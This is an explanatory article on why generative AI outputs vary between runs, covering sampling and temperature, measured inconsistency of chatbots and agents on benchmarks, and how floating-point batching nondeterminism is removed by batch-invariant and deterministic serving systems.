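# Can generative AI models be controlled? Sampling randomness, the limits of instructions, and small error rates at scale

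## How does a generative model produce an output, and where does chance come in?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. The best known are language models, which write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. Unlike ordinary software such as a spreadsheet, a generative model often gives different results for the same request. This variation is usually intended. It occurs because training gives the model a set of probabilities over possible outputs, and the model then makes a random draw from them.

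How much this randomness matters depends on the use. It does little harm if a chatbot words a birthday greeting in two ways. But companies also build agents, which are programs that act on the model's text, for example by issuing a refund or editing code. In an agent, a different random draw can lead to a different action. It therefore helps to know where chance enters the process and which differences between outputs have other causes.

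### From scores to a token

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The model takes in the user's request (the prompt) plus whatever part of the answer already exists, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the token is a likely continuation, given the patterns in the training text. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1.

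*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, say "all", adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text to get new probabilities for the next word. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. In ordinary generation the program doesn't revise earlier tokens, so an odd early choice stays in the text that every later round starts from.

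Most systems put one more number into the softmax, the temperature, written T:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has probability 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same scores (the rounded rows don't always sum to exactly 1):

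| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how much more probable the top candidate is than the others, but never the order of the candidates. The first token is about 7.4 times as probable as the second at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at 1, and 1.6 times at 2.

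So far there has been no randomness. In theory, the same model gives the same scores for the same text. Chance comes in at decoding, the procedure that turns the probabilities into an output, when it uses sampling, which picks each token by a random draw in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities. In the example at temperature 1, the first token's piece runs from 0 to 0.67, the second's from 0.67 to 0.91, and the third's from 0.91 to 1. A dart that lands at 0.80 produces the second token. At temperature 0.5, the first piece reaches 0.87, so the same dart produces the first token. What the model has learned about language affects the lengths of the pieces but not where the dart lands.

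The random numbers used in sampling are less random than they look. Computers usually get them from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed arithmetic procedure whose results look random but are fully determined by a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) includes a small program that loads two copies of GPT-2, an early and modest language model, gives both the same seed, and samples 40 tokens from each. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two texts should agree token for token. A chatbot's user normally never sees the seed, though, so for the user the draw is as good as random.

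Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero, which is why people also call it "temperature zero". (The formula divides by T, so software usually treats T = 0 as a special case.) Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners mostly avoid greedy decoding with large models because the text is generic and repetitive.

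Drawing from the entire vocabulary causes the opposite problem, because every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context. If the implausible tokens together hold only 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens is almost 1, and the model must continue the text from there. Developers therefore usually truncate the distribution, removing the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, so the set is smaller when one continuation is nearly certain and larger when many are plausible.

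### Why whole answers differ when each step is nearly certain

A model's answers can still vary from run to run when it is very sure of each token, because the small chances of picking a different token add up. Suppose the top token has probability 0.95 at each of 100 steps. Only about 0.6% of runs (0.95^100) will take the top token every time, and the average run will pick a different token five times.

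The all-favourites text is still the single most probable one. Each of the others is less likely, but there are so many that nearly every run produces one of them. Aboulalaâ compares this to a biased coin that comes up heads nine times in ten. Heads is the best bet on every toss, but a long series with no tails is very rare. Two runs are also unlikely to match each other, even on a different text. If the remaining 5% always went to a single other token, two runs would still agree at a given step only with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and over all 100 steps about once in 22,000 pairs.

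In real text, the spread of probability varies widely from one token to the next. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, produced while reasoning through competition mathematics problems at temperature 1. The researchers measured the spread at each token by its entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. For about half the tokens, entropy was below 0.01, which corresponds to roughly 99.9% on a single token (taking natural logarithms). For a fifth, it was above 0.672, about the spread of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The near-certain tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The uncertain ones, which the researchers call forks, were often words like "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning can turn in another direction.

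These proportions come from one model on one kind of task and may well differ elsewhere. Even so, concentrating the variation in fewer steps doesn't make the output repeatable. If twenty of a hundred steps were 60/40 choices and the rest were certain, the model would pick the likelier option at every step in only about one run in 27,000, much less often than in the even case.

The effect of sampling a less likely token depends on where it occurs. Swapping "big" for "large" changes nothing, but other tokens can determine what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent in a refund dispute, where the next token selects one of four actions: look up the order (0.64), escalate the case (0.20), ask a clarifying question (0.14) or deny the request (0.02). With sampling at those probabilities, roughly one customer in fifty would be denied at this step,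 even if all fifty sent the same request to the same model. Greedy decoding would look up the order for all of them.

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise, which looks like television static, and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. They refine the whole picture at once, whereas a language model chooses its output from left to right. Chance enters through the starting noise and, in some versions, through fresh noise added along the way. A seed fixes this noise just as it fixes the random draws in a language model, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture.

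### Four reasons why two outputs differ

Someone who gets two different answers usually can't tell from the answers what caused the difference. The most obvious of the four causes is the random draw, the only one that developers introduce on purpose. A fixed seed or greedy decoding removes this source of variation, but outputs can still differ, even at temperature zero, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines these numerical differences in detail.

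The model, or the text it receives, may also have changed without the user's knowledge. Chatbot providers put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. Jurafsky and Martin mention that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. A provider can edit this prompt at any time, and many systems also insert stored memories or retrieved documents. The model itself can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks, over more than four months, on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models to other people's software. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, inferring them from shifts in the models' probabilities. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public, which users might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked about earlier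 cases, two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. An unchanged model name is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses endpoints that keep the same dated label while the configuration behind it may drift.

The remaining, easily overlooked cause is a changed input. A user who asks the same question again in the same chat has changed the input, because the first question and its answer are now part of the text the model continues. An agent that reads a web page or a database gets a new input whenever the page or database changes, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not prevent a web page from changing.

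One surprising answer is very weak evidence that a provider has altered a model, since random sampling alone could have produced it. Detecting an alteration requires repeating a request many times and comparing the distribution of answers with the earlier distribution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses few tokens to do this, by looking for inputs at which even a tiny change to the model greatly shifts the distribution of outputs.

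### Repeatable, predictable, controllable, reliable

People who ask whether generative AI can be controlled tend to mean several things at once, and a model can have one of these properties without the others. A model is repeatable, or "deterministic" to engineers, if the same input gives the same output every time. It is predictable if someone can say in advance how it will behave on an input not yet tried. It is controllable if a user or developer can get the output they want with the means they have, such as the prompt and the settings. It is reliable if it does what is required at a known and sufficiently high rate.

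A language model with greedy decoding is in some ways like a vending machine with twenty unlabelled buttons. Each button always drops the same item, so the machine is repeatable, but nobody can predict what a button will drop until somebody has pressed it. A regular customer who has tried every button and kept notes can control the machine, within the limits of what it stocks. For a newcomer who wants water and presses a button at random, the machine is unreliable, and making the buttons more consistent would not help. Unlike the machine, a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all.

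A model can also be reliable without being repeatable, which is enough for many purposes. For example, a model that samples may phrase the boiling point of water in a dozen ways and get it right every time.

Researchers define these terms differently. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of controllable from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. This definition is stricter than the everyday one because every output in the desired range must be reachable through some series of user inputs from every possible starting point of the conversation. A prompt that works in one chat is not enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency and predictability as parts of reliability, and defines predictability fairly narrowly as whether an agent's stated confidence matches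 how often it succeeds. It also notes that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its owner can learn which ones they are and give them to a person. The owner can't do this with an agent that fails at random one time in ten, because it may fail on any task, including one it completed yesterday.

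## How much do outputs vary when the same request is repeated?

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from articles in nine marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each one was true or false, ten times per hypothesis. An answer counted as correct if it matched the article's finding. The researchers ran the test on GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and on GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. They scored only the verdict, so differences in wording did not affect the results.

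| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with some right and some wrong answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The abstract calls this consistency poor because ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer for more than a quarter of the hypotheses in 2025. But for about half of those, it was wrong all ten times, which is perfectly consistent. It changed its verdict on 13.2% of the hypotheses.

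The errors that ChatGPT repeated every time were the larger problem. In 2025, 20% of all answers were wrong, and hypotheses that it always got wrong accounted for 13.9 of those 20 percentage points. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer would not correct any of these errors. Many of them probably come from a tendency to say yes, because ChatGPT was right only 16.4% of the time when the research had not supported a hypothesis.

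The changing verdicts barely showed in the average accuracy. Each of the ten rounds in 2025 scored between 78% and 81%, because answers that flipped from right to wrong roughly cancelled out those that flipped from wrong to right.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published finding can be mistaken, and they don't say in describing their procedure whether each repeat began in a new chat. They also tested free versions of ChatGPT, according to Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D*, so stronger models may well do better. One product's rate also doesn't carry over to another. *Jagged competencies*, an article in the *Journal of Business Research*, describes giving ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts and data over fifteen weeks. Consistency differed significantly between the three, though the models behaved deterministically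 in some cases.

### Why lists almost never match

An answer with many parts can differ in many places when the same request is repeated. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a marketing-research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks how AI products mention brands, tested this with product recommendations. They had 600 volunteers put twelve questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, and collected 2,961 responses. One question asked for the best chef's knives for an amateur cook with less than $300 to spend, according to a summary by the marketing agency Momentic. The volunteers pasted the responses into survey forms, and the researchers compared the brands.

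When ChatGPT or Google was asked the same question twice, the chance that both responses contained the same list of brands was below 1 in 100, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. The share of responses that included a given brand was much more consistent.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose ten brands could appear in a list, and each appears in 70% of responses, independently of the others. Two responses agree about any one brand (both include it or both omit it) with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. They agree about all ten with probability 0.58^10, about 1 in 230. Nearly every pair of lists differs, but across a few hundred responses each brand will still appear in about 70% of them. A difference between two lists is therefore poor evidence that the recommendations are arbitrary.

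The test has a commercial background, since Gumshoe.ai has an interest in whether companies can usefully measure AI recommendations. The work was not peer reviewed, and neither researcher is a data scientist, according to Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools*.

The test also can't show how much of the variation came from sampling. The volunteers used live products over November and December, so search results (which can depend on the date and the user's location), stored memories and the models may also have differed between responses. When Google showed no AI Overview (the summary above its search results), the researchers used its separate AI Mode, so the Google responses came from two products.

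Researchers can remove some of these differences. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* describes 792 conversations about products, all from the Chrome browser and an internet address in the San Francisco Bay Area. This keeps location constant, but the chatbot may still search the web on one run and answer from its training on the next. To isolate sampling randomness, researchers would have to keep the model and its entire input the same, including any search results and memories, and repeat only the draw, which ordinary users of a consumer product can't do. A shopper may care only about the total variation, but the SparkToro figures don't measure sampling randomness on its own.

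### Agents that succeed once and then fail

Researchers who test agents usually give them a task with a checkable result, such as a corrected file or a changed booking, and record success or failure. The most common measure of repeated success is pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs. If researchers run each of T tasks n times, and the agent succeeds c_t times on task t, they estimate it as

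$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For each task, pass^k counts the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2. It contributes nothing to pass^5 because one run failed. A different measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises as k grows, while pass^k falls.

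An agent can solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used a set of desktop tasks called OSWorld to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly four tasks in ten.

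Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran three agents three times on each task. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows the single-run success rate cubed. This is the result to expect if every task had the same chance of success.

| Model behind the agent | Success in a single run | Success in all three runs | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
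| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

All three agents do worse over three runs than over one, but much better than the figures in the last column. Their failures are concentrated on particular tasks, and they complete many others every time. This is fairly good news for anyone deploying such an agent, because testing can identify some of the tasks it shouldn't be given.

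Some of the remaining variation comes from ambiguous instructions. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grading program accepts only one, an agent that switches between them will pass on some runs and fail on others. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, the rate of three successes in a row rose from 45% to 58% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61% to 67% for Claude, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi. However, they drew on the grading programs to do this, which a real user doesn't have, so these gains reflect the effect of ambiguity more than the improvement a careful user could achieve.

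The researchers also tested three smaller models without sampling, by setting the temperature to zero and using software that prevents other users' requests from affecting the numerical results. The rate of success in all three runs rose for two agents (from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%) and fell for the third (from 22.2% to 16.6%). All three agents were still less likely to succeed in all three runs than in a single run. An agent's input includes the screen of the computer it operates, so a small difference there can lead even a deterministic agent to act differently.

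### Half of the successes did not hold

*Agents' Last Exam* is a collection of long professional tasks, in fields such as finance and medicine, which programs grade as pass, partial or fail. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tasks five times under identical settings. Of the 87 tasks that ran to completion all five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted the other 12 as successes or not, depending on the run. On a task annotating genetic variants for clinical use, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

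The grading programs did not cause these changes. Sediqin and colleagues ran them five times on the same saved outputs and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks. They then compared five agents on 50 of the tasks. The share of tasks whose grade changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Newer models were not clearly more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5's grades changed between runs on 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 22% of the same tasks for its predecessor, Opus 5. But Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For 68 of the 180 passes by five agents on that benchmark, the agent did not pass the same task in all five runs.

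Measurements of variation are also unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in two rounds, first on the 87 tasks and then on 50 of them. Grades changed between runs on 25.3% of tasks in the first round and 46.0% in the second. Sediqin and colleagues conclude that a verdict from five runs is only a sample. However, the statistical margins around the two figures barely overlap, so something in the test conditions may also have changed. Five runs can also miss a lot of variation. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and appearing perfectly stable.

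Average scores hide most of this variation, as they did with ChatGPT's verdicts. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases, which paired each of 16 scenarios with a neutral simulated user and then an irritable one. The agent used GLM-5.1, which the researchers chose because it was capable enough to finish many tasks but unreliable enough for its results to vary. The overall quality score hardly changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet the agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on only 15 of the 32 cases. It failed all five runs on one case and had mixed results on the other 16. Averages can also vary more than this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, whom Sediqin and colleagues cite, examined 60,000 runs on a set of programming problems and found that single-run scores differed by up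 to 6 percentage points.

### Wording, conclusion and action

Whether this variation matters depends on what changes. Two chatbot answers can word the same conclusion differently, which is usually harmless, or they can reach opposite conclusions, as ChatGPT did on one hypothesis in eight. An agent can also take different actions from one run to the next, which may or may not affect the result. For example, a coding agent might write the tests first in one run and last in another, and deliver working code both times.

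Rabanser and colleagues measured results and actions separately. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one with 165 research tasks that require web browsing and files and one with 26 customer-service tasks. For results, they used a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail. They illustrate the second case with an imagined airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice, so customers with identical claims are treated differently.

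Consistency of results was low for all the models. The types of action an agent took were much more similar from run to run than their order. An agent might search, read files and run code each time, but in a different sequence. Even when the result is right, a new sequence can make the agent's work harder to audit or undo. The amount of computation also varied widely, especially on the research tasks, so the same request could cost quite different sums.

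Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model varies more in its approach because it has more ways to solve a task. They used two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents running with ordinary sampling could be even less consistent.

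## Can the randomness be removed?

A fixed seed or greedy decoding removes the random draw. On a private computer that handles one request at a time, this usually produces the same text every time. The output of hosted models, which companies run on shared servers, often still varies because rounding in the arithmetic depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Engineers can remove this variation too, and the computing overhead of doing so has fallen quickly since 2025.

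*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Atıl and colleagues, who found that every hosted model they tested gave varying output at settings that should have been deterministic. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect under controlled conditions by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. It let each answer run to 1,000 tokens and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

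All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference is harmless. Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 different texts, so the others must have diverged later. When Thinking Machines changed the arithmetic so that other requests could not affect it, all 1,000 texts were identical.

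### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Rounding removes the other two fours in the same way, so the total is 1000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs instead, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

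Language models commonly compute in a format called BF16, which has even fewer digits than this. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the small numbers to 1 separately, rounding removes both and the total is 1. If it adds them to each other first, the total rounds to 1.0078.

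The order changes because servers process requests in batches of varying size. Most large models run on GPUs, which work most efficiently on many requests at once, so a server groups requests into a batch that grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers that a kernel has to add. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two processing units, each of which adds two numbers, so that neither is idle. In a batch of four rows, both units have enough work, so one unit adds the whole row from left to right. These are the two orders in the example with 1000 and three fours. The same request would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one, because the number of other people's requests affects the rounding,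 even though their content isn't used in the calculation.

Besides batch size, the way a server handles a prompt can change how the additions are grouped. The server may process a long prompt in one pass or in several pieces, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text.

These errors are tiny, and most have no effect on greedy decoding because the top token is usually well ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another setup, with the same preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. The gap between the two logits had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost nothing. For logits between 16 and 32, 0.125 is the smallest difference that BF16 can represent, so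 a single rounding could explain the change.

After one such flip, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then at a load of six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs then differed again almost at once. Some of these later differences may come from comparing the texts position by position, since one extra word shifts everything after it.

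### The older explanation

Many engineers have attributed the variation to the GPU. A GPU runs thousands of small computations, called threads, at the same time. If each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the results are added in the order the threads finish, which can change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation.

Operations of this kind, called atomic adds, do exist, but according to Thinking Machines, the computation that produces a language model's scores typically contains none. As a check, the company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time, even though the GPU ran many threads at once.

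If thread timing caused the variation, a single user with a private GPU would also see it. If batching is the cause, a server that receives the same requests, grouped in the same way, will return the same answers. The variation looks random to each user only because no user can see or control what the others send. Batching also affects models that run on other kinds of processor, so replacing the GPUs would not help.

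### How much the rounding changes results

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives their results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The second and third columns show the standard deviation, or typical spread, across the setups. FP32 is a more precise number format, with about seven significant digits.

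| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) | Accuracy in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9,190 | no spread |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9,349 | no spread |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 | no spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 | no spread |

The reasoning models vary more, probably because their longer answers contain more near-ties and leave more text for a flip to affect. On a test of 30 problems, the 9.15-point variation amounts to fewer than three answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. The setups also differed in hardware, so these results show how much scores can vary when two laboratories run the same test on different machines, not how much one server varies from hour to hour.

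Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Detent*. They gave 1,319 school-level mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load on the same hardware, again with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so most of the changes again did not show in the average score.

### Ways to make the arithmetic repeatable

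One remedy is to compute with more digits. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked through MATH500 in BF16, its outputs diverged between setups on more than 90% of the problems. In FP32 they diverged on 2.2%. However, FP32 doubles the memory and time the model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging problems below 3.4%. Both methods make the rounding errors smaller, so fewer near-ties flip, but the order of addition can still vary.

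Batch-invariant kernels always split up and add a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines used such kernels to get its 1,000 identical texts. They are slower because no single method suits every batch size. Always splitting the sums adds unnecessary work in large batches, while never splitting them leaves parts of the GPU idle in small ones.

The company tested the speed with a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU. Producing 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, have since added modes that work on the same principle.

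Gond and colleagues object that these modes slow down everyone using the server. In their test of SGLang, eleven simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens per second in the normal mode. When one of the eleven required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens in the normal, fast way and then checks them. The check runs the model again over a short stretch of new tokens, in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces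 the stored intermediate results with those from the check, since hidden rounding differences could otherwise affect later tokens.

Only requests that need repeatable output go through this process. With one such request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the normal rate. Checking short stretches of tokens is less efficient, but checking long ones wastes more work when a mismatch occurs. With stretches of 32 tokens, the server had to recompute about 7% of its tokens, compared with 46% for stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

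Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, prevents mismatches by keeping the batch size constant. This works because most fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. In tests on three large models, it handled 15 to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

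The gain depends on having enough work to fill the batch. With only one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places, so it suits large jobs such as model testing better than a chat service with little traffic. Zhao and colleagues support its repeatability with a proof, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer. Texts often diverge only after hundreds of tokens, so comparing such short answers would reveal little. But they also compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can expose a rounding difference long before any token changes.

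Detent, by Xin and colleagues, has the smallest reported slowdown. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation arises when the server chooses between kernels according to the batch. Detent fixes the few values that drive this choice (six for one model they tested and nine for another) and tunes them in advance to the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang. If the traffic changes, the server can take up to four times as long without retuning as it would with the right values, but retuning can change the generated texts.

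These performance figures are hard to compare, because the models, hardware and loads differ, and each team measured its own system against its competitors. Xin and colleagues, for example, found LLM-42 slower than their own system, Detent, even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable output. They tested their own adaptation of LLM-42, although they report that its speed under live traffic was within 1.1% of the original's.

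### Whether a "deterministic mode" keeps its promise

A server with batch-invariant kernels can still give varying results, for instance because it divides a prompt differently or reuses stored results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines repeatability for the whole serving system. Under a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must get bitwise identical logits at every position that both reach.

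They tested existing software against this definition on a single GPU. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons gave identical logits when the same prompt ran in different batches.

| Software and mode | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

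The repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang passed this test with Llama but not with Gemma, a small model from Google. One reason is that a kernel for Gemma's attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) still adapted to the longest text in the batch. A mismatch in the logits often leaves the text unchanged, so users would notice fewer differences than these results suggest. Still, anyone who needs exact repeatability should test the particular model rather than rely on the name of the mode.

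Vosti is the serving program that Qin and colleagues wrote to satisfy their definition. They backed it with a proof that a computer can check, one part covering the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results and another covering the kernels. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons in tests on seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. The proof relies on unproven assumptions, including that the compiler translates the kernels correctly for the GPU. Its guarantee does not extend across different hardware, compilers or number formats, and it does not cover whether the answers are correct.

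New kernels can bring the problem back. Programmers increasingly use AI agents to write kernels, and the agents' usual targets are speed and approximate correctness. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance was relevant and found that 19 lacked it. In a separate experiment, the researchers added an automatic check to the agents' kernel-writing process. The share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

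### Sampling can be repeatable too

A server that samples instead of using greedy decoding can still produce repeatable text if its arithmetic is repeatable and each request gets the same random numbers every time. An ordinary seed doesn't guarantee this on a shared server, because the usual sampling function draws numbers for the entire batch, and the numbers a request gets can depend on the other requests in it. CoRun solves this by keeping a separate random generator for each request. SGLang has a function that calculates the random numbers from the request's own seed.

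Small oversights can make outputs irreproducible again. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. With Detent, each of the 512 answers they sampled at temperature 1 stayed the same when they regenerated it in different batches.

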